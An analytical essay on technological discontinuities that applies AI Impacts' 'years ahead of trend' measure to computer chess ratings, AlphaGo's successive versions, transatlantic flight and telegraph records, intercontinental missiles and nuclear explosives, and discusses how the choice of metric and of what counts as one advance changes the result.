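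This estimate is rough. Grace thought hardware had accounted for about half of the long-run progress in chess, though the evidence was very noisy. Half of 57 points a year is about 28, and at that pace Rybka would have been 5.5 years early, which is still well below ten years.

The hardware part of the jump was partly due to the association's timetable. Computers improved steadily between 2001 and 2008, but the leading programs on the list got the benefit all at once, when the testers bought new machines. Only Rybka's part of the jump is much use for studying sudden advances in technology.

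### Chess programs after 2018

AI Impacts' trend ended in 2018, just before neural networks changed how most of the best chess programs evaluate a position. Stockfish, a free program that led the list at the end of 2018, scored positions using rules that its programmers wrote and tuned. Version 12, released in 2020, added a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses a much larger network and runs on a graphics card.

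*SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) is the final edition of the SSDF list. It draws on 164,540 games between 440 programs and computers. Lc0 0.29.0 is at the top with 3,586 points, four ahead of Stockfish 16.

| End of year | Best rating | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 2007 | 1,631 to 2,935 | 57 points |
| 2007 to 2008 | 2,935 to 3,238 | 303 points |
| 2008 to 2013 | 3,238 to 3,241 | less than 1 point |
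| 2013 to 2018 | 3,241 to 3,502 | 52 points |
| 2018 to 2023 | 3,502 to 3,586 | 17 points |

If AI Impacts' rule is extended to these years, there is no new jump. The average gain from 1984 to 2018 was 55 points a year, so the 84 points gained over the next five years equal about a year and a half of progress at that rate. The largest gain in any of those years was 44 points, in 2020, which is still below the earlier average. Every later year-end record was also below the old trend.

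Provisional ratings can fall as more games are played. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reported that Lc0 0.29.0 had become the first program on the list to pass 3,600, with 3,610 points after 297 games. By December it had played 600 games and its rating was 24 points lower. The previous version, Lc0 0.28.2, entered at 3,591 in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) and had dropped to 3,575 by the end of that year. A rating that has just taken the lead is more likely than others to be partly due to luck. AI Impacts' practice of recording only values it was confident of is therefore sensible, though even 3,610 would have been well below the old trend.

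Comparing versions of Stockfish is a better way to look for the effect of neural networks, because the association tested all of them on the same type of computer. The final list gives these ratings.

| Version | Rating | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10 | 3,502 | |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,529 | +27 |
| Stockfish 12 (first with a neural network) | 3,547 | +18 |
| Stockfish 13 | 3,569 | +22 |
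| Stockfish 14 | 3,556 | −13 |
| Stockfish 15 | 3,573 | +17 |
| Stockfish 16 | 3,582 | +9 |

The gain from version 11 to version 12 was smaller than the one before it. Each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 50 points, so the real gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 60 points, and even 60 points would be only about one year of progress at the old pace.

Another program, Booot, gained somewhat more. Sandin (2022) reported in *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* that its programmer, Alex Morozov, had added a neural network to version 7, which was rated 42 points above version 6.5. On the final list the gap was 51 points, still slightly less than a year of progress. Morozov may also have made other improvements between the two versions, so the network's contribution is uncertain.

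Neural networks therefore produced only small gains on the SSDF list, with no visible jump. They still mattered to chess. By the end of 2023 a neural-network program led the list, and Stockfish had kept its network in every version since the twelfth. There are two likely reasons why the list might not have shown a large improvement.

One explanation for the slower rise in ratings after 2018 is that the association did not keep upgrading its computers. Most of the leading programs of 2018 to 2023 ran on the same type of processor, which had been on the list since 2017. When the final list appeared, one reader asked for an upgrade to a chip about four times as fast. A similar lack of upgrades held back the ratings between 2001 and 2007, but they still rose by 38 points a year. After 2018 they rose by 17 points a year, less than half as fast, so old hardware is probably not the whole explanation.

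### How close chess programs are to perfect play

The other likely reason is that the best programs have little room left to improve. In every chess position, at least one move leads to the best result the player can force. A program that always found such a move could not improve, and its rating would be an upper limit for all others.

Felten explained how to estimate this limit from the mistakes that strong programs make. Suppose a program plays a less-than-perfect move 1 percent of the time, and a game lasts fifty moves for each side. The program makes one mistake every two games on average. If it plays half its games without a mistake, it should do as well in those games as a perfect opponent and earn half the points. Even if it lost all the rest, it would score 25 percent overall. That score corresponds to a rating gap of about 200 points, so the perfect player can be at most about 200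 points stronger.

Felten wrote that the computer scientist Ken Regan and others had used actual error rates to estimate a perfect player's rating at around 3,600. Stockfish was then rated about 3,400, and the new AlphaZero perhaps 3,500. Felten therefore expected ratings to level off within a few years. The SSDF ratings flattened soon afterwards, just below the estimated limit.

If the limit of the SSDF scale is about 3,600, it restricts the size of any jump that the list could have recorded. At the end of 2007 the best program was 665 points below that limit, so a perfect program in 2008 would have been less than eleven years early, just above the ten-year threshold. After Rybka's leap, the remaining gap was 362 points, or 5.4 years of progress, so no later program could have come ten years early. The calculation also ruled out a ten-year jump in the raw ImageNet error in 2012.

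The limit is far from certain, however. AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of no upper bound to chess performance. Some limit must exist because no one can play better than perfectly, but estimating its rating requires assumptions about how often strong programs err and how much each mistake affects the result. A rating also depends on the opponents and opening moves that the testers choose, so a limit of 3,600 on one list might be a very different number on another.

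Chess programs have continued to improve in newer tests. Stefan Pohl, who runs a rating list for them, rated Stockfish 19 at 3,905 in November 2026 and a development version from that month at 3,920. He calls these points "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks programs so far beyond human strength can't be given a realistic human rating. His ratings can't extend the SSDF trend, because he fixed his scale by setting Stockfish 19 at 3,905. Converting a new program's gain into years of prior progress would require earlier results from Pohl's own list.

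## What counts as one jump: AlphaGo

AI Impacts did not measure progress in Go or investigate the claim about AlphaZero, so every figure for the size of AlphaGo's jump is either someone else's estimate or a calculation from published ratings.

The estimates range from a few years to more than ten, partly because DeepMind introduced four main versions of AlphaGo in two years. At the long-run pace of computer Go, no single version was ten years ahead of the trend, but the four together were almost eleven years ahead.

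### The trend before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. The gap in their skill can be measured by how many stones of head start the weaker player needs to make the game even. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Each rank is worth about one stone. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much smaller steps.

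Grace reported that Go programs gained an average of one stone a year over three decades. Some of the best evidence for this rate came from KGS, a website where programs play against people and earn ordinary ranks. A version of the program Zen gained nearly one dan a year there up to 2013.

The earlier data are poor. David Fotland, who wrote the Go program The Many Faces of Go, warned that programs before KGS seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace (2020) repeats this warning in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* and estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, but does not measure any jump along the way.

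Match results are also hard to compare. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, plots well-known games between leading programs and people. The programs ran on anything from two-core laptops to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that AlphaGo used in October 2015, and the human players' ranks came from several national and online systems. Such errors matter less over thirty years, because a three-stone error in the trend's first estimate would change the average pace by only a tenth of a stone a year.

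In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated this trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, according to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs were improving by about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, about a year later than Yamashita predicted and about eight years earlier than Bostrom suggested.

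The treatment of professional ranks may explain much of the difference. In March 2014 the program Crazy Stone reached 6 dan on KGS, with ten ranks still above it (7 dan and the nine professional ranks). At one rank a year, a program would have reached the top in 2024, eight years after AlphaGo beat Lee. But computer-go.info counts a professional rank as only a third of a stone, and treats a professional 9 dan as equal to an amateur 9 dan. By that conversion, Crazy Stone was three stones from the top, and at the same yearly rate a program would have reached it in 2017, one year after AlphaGo's victory.

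The trend had also slowed before AlphaGo. Crazy Stone took more than two years to rise from 5 dan to 6 dan on KGS. Against top professionals, Zen won with a head start of four stones in 2012 and still needed three in March 2016. Individual games are weak evidence, but these suggest a pace well below one stone a year.

Neural networks then brought rapid progress outside DeepMind. Brundage noted that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly using neural networks. A Facebook program, darkfmcts3, had gained two or three dan within a few months. By the time AlphaGo's developers announced their results, the programs they had used for comparison were therefore already a little out of date.

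### The first estimates

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none the previous October. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "a break of at least one decade faster than trend", and attributed the observation to AlphaGo's developers.

In the developers' announcement, *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat one of the elite professionals. The announcement gave a forecast of when an event would happen rather than a measured trend, and that event had not yet happened in January 2016. Fan was a professional 2 dan, while Lee was a 9 dan.

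AlphaGo's games against other programs give a rough estimate of its lead. A single-machine version won 499 of 500 games, and it could also beat the other programs when they started with four free moves. Its 99.8 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. At 200 points a year, the pace that Paul Christiano later estimated for Go programs, that is a little over five years of progress. The discontinuity is smaller, because some time had passed since the earlier programs set their records. The estimate is imprecise, since a second loss would have reduced the estimated lead to 960 points. Still, the results available in January 2016 do not easily support a ten-year jump.

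Miles Brundage, who studied AI policy and forecasting, wrote a month later that AlphaGo was "perhaps" a few years ahead of schedule, but doubted that it would be ahead at all after adjusting for the hardware, data and number of people behind it. Brundage also questioned how surprised the experts had been. Nobody had surveyed expert opinion rigorously. Rémi Coulom, the author of Crazy Stone, had expected to wait another decade, but Michael Bowling, who led work on a program that essentially solved a form of poker, had said in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

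### Christiano's calculation

In a written conversation about AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano tried to estimate the size of AlphaGo's jump, first by measuring it in stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980 and had reached amateur 4 or 5 dan in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and faster hardware explained about one of those stones. On these figures, that version was barely ahead of the trend.

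But AlphaGo was still improving quickly, so Christiano thought it fairer to judge the program after its progress had slowed. The best later version was stronger by about another eight stones. Christiano put that version seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of those stones to computing power, and suggested a jump of five or six years.

Christiano then repeated the calculation in Elo points. DeepMind's conversion made one stone equal to 230 points, and Christiano estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. The best version was about 3,200 points stronger than the leading program of 2012. (Christiano called it AlphaZero, but the paper cited was about its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.) The calculation is:

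3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

The gain equaled 16 years of prior progress but took five, so the program was 11 years early. Christiano made two corrections to this estimate. At least two of the years came from the extra hardware the program used during games. The ratings also came partly from games between versions of the same program, and Christiano thought such games exaggerate differences between very strong players. This is plausible because a program that trains against itself can become especially good at beating opponents that play like it.

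These corrections reduced the estimate to between seven and nine years. In a later edit, Christiano gave a best guess of about ten years and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

The result depends heavily on the assumed pace. At one stone a year and 230 points a stone, the jump before corrections is 8.9 years instead of 11. The difference between 200 and 230 points a year is smaller than the uncertainty in the early Go data, but it determines whether AlphaGo meets the ten-year threshold.

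### Stones and Elo points

Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's use of handicap stones to measure strength. He argued that Elo was the obvious metric, and that someone who already knew the outcome could have searched for another that made AlphaGo look predictable. Professional ranks are close together in stones but might not be in Elo points. Yudkowsky asked what the history of computer chess would look like if people measured strength in pawn handicaps, with the stronger player starting a few pawns short.

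Christiano answered that "stone" was only a name for a fixed number of Elo points, equal to what one stone is worth among ordinary amateurs. The graph of earlier progress also dated from before AlphaGo, so nobody had chosen it with hindsight. This answers the charge of choosing a convenient metric. But the estimate rose from about six years to about ten only when Christiano worked directly in Elo points, so Yudkowsky was right to press for that calculation.

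The jump would be smaller if measured in real handicap stones. DeepMind said in 2017 that the version that beat Lee could give the version that beat Fan a three-stone head start, and that the next version, Master, was three stones stronger again. The first step was 595 Elo points, or 2.6 stones at 230 points each, which is fairly close to DeepMind's figure. The second was 1,119 points, or 4.9 stones, which is well above it. Games between related programs may have inflated Master's rating, or one stone may be worth more Elo points when both players are extremely strong.

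If the best earlier programs were four or five stones weaker than the first AlphaGo, and AlphaGo Zero was at most about one and a half stones stronger than Master, the total gain was around 12 stones. At one stone a year, that is about six years ahead of trend, compared with 11 years when measured in Elo points. But there is no strong reason to prefer stones, and AI Impacts itself had proposed Elo points for Go.

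Yudkowsky also doubted that programs had reached amateur 5 dan by 2012, because they might have earned the rank under special conditions. His doubt has some basis, since Zen reached 5 dan in 2011 in games with 15 seconds per move, and such fast games tend to favour computers. But Zen's victory over a professional 9 dan in 2012, with four extra stones, suggests a similar rank. The website computer-go.info values a four-stone head start at three and a half stones, which would make Zen about an amateur 5½ dan. If the programs of 2012 were weaker than 5 dan, the earlier trend was slower and AlphaGo gained more in the years that followed, both of which would make the jump larger.

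### Adjusting for hardware and effort

DeepMind tested the first AlphaGo on different numbers of chips, with two seconds of thinking time per move. Its rating was 2,181 with 48 processors and one graphics chip, and 3,168 with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. The extra hardware alone therefore added nearly 1,000 points, or about five years of progress at 200 points a year.

Brundage pointed out that the weakest of these versions was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no better than the newest Zen. Its gain over Crazy Stone, which was rated about 1,900, was equivalent to less than a year and a half of prior progress. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan more than a year and a half earlier, so this version was not ahead of the trend.

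That comparison is sensitive to hardware, because adding a second graphics chip raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points. Crazy Stone used no graphics chips, so it is unclear which version of AlphaGo had equivalent hardware. Brundage thought a fair test would run AlphaGo and Facebook's darkfmcts3 on the same machines, but no such test was available.

Christiano subtracted two years for extra hardware, which left nine of the original 11 years. This removes only the hardware gains beyond the usual ones, because the old pace of 200 points a year already included ordinary improvements in computers. The alternative, as with Rybka, is to remove all hardware gains from both the leap and the earlier trend. This can make the jump larger in years because it slows that trend.

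Grace estimated that hardware had accounted for about half of progress in Go, which would leave about 100 points a year for software. Over five years, ordinary hardware progress would have contributed 500 of the 3,200 points, and the extra hardware another 400. The remaining 2,300 points equal 23 years of software progress, so the software was 18 years ahead. This figure is rough, because Grace's estimate came from experiments on how much programs gain when their computing power doubles, and those gains shrink with each doubling. But it suggests that adjusting for hardware does not necessarily make AlphaGo look more ordinary.

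The later versions also needed much less hardware to play. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) charts the power each version required. The version that beat Fan used 176 graphics chips that could draw more than 40,000 watts. The one that beat Lee used 48 of Google's own neural network chips, at about 10,000 watts, while Master and AlphaGo Zero used only four. Master's gain of 1,119 points therefore did not come from more hardware during play. These figures do not cover training, and AlphaGo Zero played against itself for 40 days to reach its full strength.

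Brundage's concern about data became less important for the same reason. The first AlphaGo learned from 30 million moves by human experts, and Brundage could not tell how much of its strength depended on those moves. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and became stronger than every earlier version.

Effort is harder to adjust for. Most earlier Go programs came from one or two people or a university group, while 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. Brundage argued that forecasters should have expected a large, expert team to beat a trend set by small ones. This is a good reason not to credit the whole jump to a brilliant idea, but a weaker reason to count the jump as smaller, because a sudden increase in effort can make progress abrupt. A measure of how much warning people will have should include the gains from a large company entering a neglected field, unless its decision to enter was public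 well in advance.

### Four records or one

DeepMind's *Nature* paper of October 2017 gives Elo ratings for all four versions of AlphaGo. Silver and Hassabis charted Crazy Stone on the same scale, at about 1,900. The table applies AI Impacts' formula to these ratings, with a prior rate of 200 points a year. Like Christiano's calculation, the table dates the earlier record to 2012, when Crazy Stone was a 5 dan on KGS. It dates Master to its first series of online games against professionals, which ended in January 2017.

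| Version | Date | Rating | Gain | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | January 2012 | about 1,900 | | | | |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,244 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 years |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 years |
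| All four as one advance | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,285 | 16.4 | 5.8 | 10.7 years |

None of the four versions comes close to the ten-year threshold on its own, but together they pass it. AI Impacts adds each record to the trend before measuring the next one, which makes the separate figures slightly smaller. If the earlier trend covered 30 years, the figures for the last three versions fall to 2.4, 4.0 and 0.5 years.

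If the prior rate stays fixed, the separate discontinuities add up to the discontinuity of the whole series. An 11-year jump can therefore disappear from a count of ten-year jumps just because its developers published an intermediate result. If DeepMind had developed the same programs on the same dates but kept them secret until October 2017, AlphaGo Zero would have appeared as a single record, 10.7 years early.

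At the same rate of progress, AI will tend to produce more records than older technologies such as shipbuilding, with smaller jumps between them. Software developers can test and announce a new version every few months, while a shipbuilder cannot launch a series of slightly larger hulls on the way to a very large one.

Year-end ratings, which AI Impacts used for chess, would be a compromise between the two extremes, but the result would depend on when Master starts to count. Master began to play online on 29 December 2016. If it counts as the leader for 2016, that year's gain is 1,714 points, which is 7.6 years ahead of trend. If it counts only from its May 2017 match against Ke Jie, who was the world's top-ranked player at the time, the largest yearly jump is 6.2 years, in 2017. A list like the Swedish chess list, limited to programs that people could buy or download, would have left out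 all four AlphaGo versions.

The total of 10.7 years is close enough to the ten-year threshold that a small error could put the true figure below it. This would happen if games between related programs inflated the total gain by just 140 points. The next table shows how other reasonable assumptions change the results, with the prior rate fixed in each case.

| Prior rate | Date of Crazy Stone's rating | Largest single version | All four as one advance |
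|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points a year | January 2012 | 4.8 years | 10.7 years |
| 230 points a year | January 2012 | 4.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 200 points a year | March 2014 | 4.8 years | 12.8 years |
| 106 points a year | March 2014 | 10.1 years | 27.4 years |

The later date may be more accurate, because DeepMind probably tested a newer Crazy Stone than the one that reached 5 dan in 2012. The rate of 106 points a year comes from Crazy Stone's rise of one dan between January 2012 and March 2014. At that pace, AlphaGo Fan was a ten-year jump by itself. But a trend based on two whole-number ranks is even weaker than one based on the two ImageNet contests before AlexNet, and Crazy Stone may have been close to promotion for much of that time. At the long-run pace of 200 points a year, AlphaGo counts as a substantial discontinuity only if the four versions count as one advance.

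There is a good case for treating the four versions of AlphaGo as one jump. AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as the effect of "a particular technological advance". All four versions came from one project and combined deep neural networks with a search through possible moves. The first version was a prototype, as Christiano and colleagues discussed, and a prototype can perform far below the level a new method will soon reach.

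One reason to count the versions of AlphaGo as separate records is that the methods changed between them. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, used one neural network instead of two, and no longer played out fast random games to judge a position. Silver and Hassabis said the new algorithm made the system much more powerful and efficient. The same team had these later ideas, but that alone is a weak reason to count them as part of the 2015 advance.

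People could also learn from each version before the next one appeared. In January 2016, Fotland predicted that several strong programs would use very similar techniques within a year. By early March, forecasters on the websites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance of beating Lee. The separate figures are therefore more useful for judging how much warning people had, while the combined figure better shows how far one team could move beyond the old trend before others caught up.

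Much of that combined progress came after programs had overtaken people. According to *truth from zero* (2017), AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 1,500 points above the best human players' ratings. Nearly half of the gain since Crazy Stone was therefore above the human level. The combined discontinuity up to AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat a leading professional, was only five years. Someone mainly interested in when computers overtake people would count those five years and leave out the later progress that brings the total above ten.

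AlphaZero did not extend this series, because its Go rating was below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. It could also play several games, but AI Impacts questioned whether anyone had previously cared enough about that ability to work on it. If no one had, there is no earlier rate of progress to compare it with, so the size of the jump in years is undefined.

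## The choice of metric: flight, nuclear weapons and other technologies

The size of AlphaGo's jump depended on whether its four versions counted as one advance. For other technologies, the choice of metric can matter even more, because an invention usually improves several things by different amounts. People can judge an aircraft by its speed in the air or by how quickly it crosses an ocean, and a bomb by its explosive energy per kilogram or per dollar.

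### Flight

Airspeed records improved fairly smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and reports only one discontinuity of more than ten years. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the record from 822 miles per hour to 1,132. The record had been rising by about 16 miles per hour a year, so the gain equaled almost 20 years of progress, or 19 after subtracting the half-year since the previous record. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, the government commissioned the plane because Britain was far behind in supersonic design.

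By contrast, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast anyone could carry a weapon across the ocean. The metric includes any vehicle that could have carried a weapon, whether or not it did. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight in June 1919, taking a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours at an average speed of 106 knots (122 miles per hour).

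Ocean liners held the record before 1919. Their best average speed rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or by 0.22 knots a year. The bomber came about ten years after the last liner record and was 80 knots faster, which equals 361 years of progress at the liners' pace. If the liners' trend was exponential instead of linear, the discontinuity is about 101 years.

The 1919 flight was not a jump in airspeed. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one of them could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. Grace pointed out that the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

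The long wait for planes with enough range to cross the ocean made the jump much larger. The 1919 plane was 80 knots faster than the 1903 plane, a gain of five knots a year, compared with 0.22 knots a year for liners. If planes had improved steadily by five knots a year and had been able to cross the ocean in 1910, they would have done so at about 61 knots, roughly 160 years ahead of the liners' trend. Each further year of waiting would have added about 22 years to the discontinuity.

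The First World War probably made the wait longer. The *Daily Mail* suspended its large prize for the crossing during the war, and several teams prepared to compete for it once peace returned.

The first aircraft to cross the Atlantic did not set a speed record, because it flew in several hops and took more than ten days. The fastest liners needed only about five. Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop flight across a few weeks later, at about four times the speed of a ship.

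Later Atlantic records were also less regular than airspeed records. AI Impacts found these discontinuities in the speed of passenger travel after 1919.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (knots) | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 years |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 years |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 years |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 years |

None of these four was robust, because the records were few and the trend kept changing. Progress may have been irregular because airlines and pilots no longer cared much about the record. Liner companies had competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular passenger ship, and their records between 1841 and 1909 contain only one discontinuity, which barely reached ten years. By contrast, the fastest crossing by a subsonic airliner was made in 1979 in a plane built in 1965, and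 AI Impacts thought somebody could plausibly have set that record much earlier. When few people are trying to beat a record, a large improvement can be possible for years before anyone makes it.

### Telegraph cables

The telegraph was another technology whose speed counted only once it could cross the ocean. Telegraphs already worked on land, but before the first transatlantic cable in 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. AI Impacts calculated that the cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend in the speed of sending a 140-character message, even though it worked for only about a month.

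Whether the cable counts as a jump depends on the length of the message. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, or almost ten minutes per word. Grace estimated that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. For a long report, the cable was therefore not a jump, and possibly not even an improvement.

A moderately longer message makes the discontinuity much smaller. In AI Impacts' data, the 140-character message crossed at an effective speed of 455 knots, compared with 14 knots for the fastest ship. A message four times as long would have taken about four times as long to transmit, so its effective speed would have been about 114 knots. At the ships' earlier rate of progress, that is about 470 years ahead of trend instead of 2,085.

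After the cable failed, messages went by ship again until a second working cable opened in 1866. It was much faster, at an effective speed of about 35,000 knots, and AI Impacts put it 1,335 years ahead of a trend that already included the first cable. The long gap between the cables was mostly due to a lack of support. Grace thought that Cyrus Field, a persistent businessman, may have brought the working cable forward by years, but that this would hardly have changed the size of either jump.

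Telecommunications improved smoothly on a broader metric, the bandwidth-distance product, which is the amount of information a link can carry per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in this metric between 1840 and 2015, or in the total bandwidth of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018. In January 2023, AI Impacts warned that its telecommunications page contained uncorrected errors, but said they probably did not affect this conclusion.

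### Intercontinental missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. By Grace's rough calculation, it cut the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts estimated the missile's speed at about 10,000 knots, compared with 288 knots for the Lockheed Constellation in 1945. It estimated the discontinuity at about 500 years of prior progress.

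Range matters here for a different reason than it did for aircraft. A slow plane can fly a long way if it carries enough fuel, but a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a high speed to travel far. On a flat Earth without air, the greatest distance it can cover is:

range = (launch speed)² / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, this formula gives a launch speed of about 9,800 knots. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, the missile travels horizontally at about 7,000 knots. Even at that speed, the first missile to cross the ocean would have been about 360 years ahead of the trend that AI Impacts used.

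There would have been no jump if planes had already been as fast as the first missile with enough range. But rockets were improving faster than planes, and a missile had to be much faster than any plane of the time to cross the ocean. Grace observed that someone who watched both trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. Forecasters can therefore sometimes anticipate a discontinuity of hundreds of years if they also follow the technology that is about to cross the threshold.

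The figure of 500 years depends on assuming linear progress. AI Impacts based it on a short trend, from 138 knots in 1937 to 288 knots in 1945, or about 18 knots a year. If speed had instead grown exponentially, it would have doubled about every eight years, and the missile would have been only 28 years early. Starting the exponential trend with the 1919 flight makes the missile about 82 years early. AI Impacts was right that uncertainty about the missile's exact speed makes little difference, but the choice between a linear and an exponential trend determines whether the jump exceeds a century.

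### Nuclear weapons by weight and by price

The usual metric for nuclear weapons is the relative effectiveness factor, which is the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of another explosive. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports a discontinuity of about 7,000 years on this metric.

Rounded figures are enough to show where this number comes from. Grace reported that explosives improved from a factor of about 0.5 to about 2 over a thousand years. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Fat Man, the atomic bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes another 11.1 doublings:

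11.1 × 500 = about 5,600 years

The unrounded data run from gunpowder in the year 800, at 0.5, to the explosive hexanitrobenzene in 1942, at 1.85. By those figures, the factor doubled about every 605 years, and the bomb came 6,800 years ahead of that trend.

A linear trend gives a far larger number. A rise from 0.5 to 2 over a thousand years is 0.0015 a year, so the further rise of 4,498 would take three million years (3.8 million with the unrounded data). The bomb is an enormous jump on either trend, but the linear figure is so large mostly because a straight line is a poor model for an improvement of more than two-thousandfold.

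The result is less sensitive to gaps in the data. AI Impacts left out many explosives between 800 and 1942, but checked that none before Fat Man was better than hexanitrobenzene. An exponential trend that excludes gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's advantage, because the bomb's weight includes the casing and other parts, while the figures for conventional explosives include only the explosive.

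The first atomic bombs were not clearly an improvement in cost per unit of explosive energy. AI Impacts compared the cost of getting the explosive energy of one ton of TNT from several sources, in roughly 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Atomic bombs by 1946, cost of producing one more | $16,800 |
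| Atomic bombs by 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons the United States planned in 2013 | $400 |

An additional atomic bomb cost about 60 percent more than TNT with the same explosive energy. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American program that developed the bomb, the same energy cost more than ten times as much as it did from TNT.

These estimates are weak. The price of an additional bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked a pilot before takeoff whether he knew what the bomb cost. The conventional prices cover only the explosive material, which may have been a small part of a finished bomb's cost, so conventional weapons could have been considerably more expensive than the table's figures. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in years. The evidence shows only that atomic bombs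 were not obviously cheaper in the 1940s. If the 2013 estimate is roughly right, they became much cheaper at some point in the following seven decades.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a general reason for the difference between weight and price. People search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones, so progress on those metrics may be smoother. Armies care somewhat more about the cost of destroying a target than about the weight of the explosive. The history of the Blue Riband also fits this idea, but the missile fits it less well, because the speed of a nuclear attack mattered greatly to both superpowers in 1957.

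### Why the first atomic bomb was so powerful

Researchers have proposed several causes for the jump in explosive power. The most basic is that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy stored in different materials. Complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Even the weakest nuclear source on the list holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical fuel, with nothing in between.

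This gap doesn't fully explain the jump, because the first device to use a new energy source can be a bad one. Jet engines could ultimately push cars much faster than piston engines could, but the first jet car to hold the land speed record was not ahead of the trend. Fat Man was very inefficient. Weight for weight, it released less than a thousandth of the energy that uranium can provide, but it was still more than two thousand times as powerful as the best chemical explosive. The first atomic bomb could in principle have released no more energy than the same weight of TNT.

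Grace argued that the chain reaction ruled this out. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split other atoms. The reaction can sustain itself only if there is a minimum amount of fissile material, called the critical mass. With less, there is no nuclear explosion. A country that spent a little on nuclear weapons every year would therefore have had no weapon for a long time and then suddenly a powerful one.

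One reader objected that very weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with lower-grade plutonium can "fizzle", blowing itself apart before much of the material has reacted. The United States also built the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon with a yield of about ten tons of TNT, within the range of very large conventional explosions. Another commenter replied that the metric is power for a given weight, and that the Davy Crockett was much closer to other nuclear weapons on that measure.

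The reply is a good defense of the jump in explosive density, but the objection still weakens the claim that feeble nuclear weapons were impossible. The reader gave other reasons why none preceded the first powerful bomb, such as the extreme scarcity of uranium and plutonium and the military's lack of interest in a small bomb. If fissile material is scarce and a full-sized bomb is not much harder to design, there is little reason to build a weak one first.

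Heavy spending is another possible cause. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. Physicists mostly didn't consider nuclear weapons plausible until about 1939. By then a huge effort was already worthwhile, so there was no period of small projects and gradual progress.

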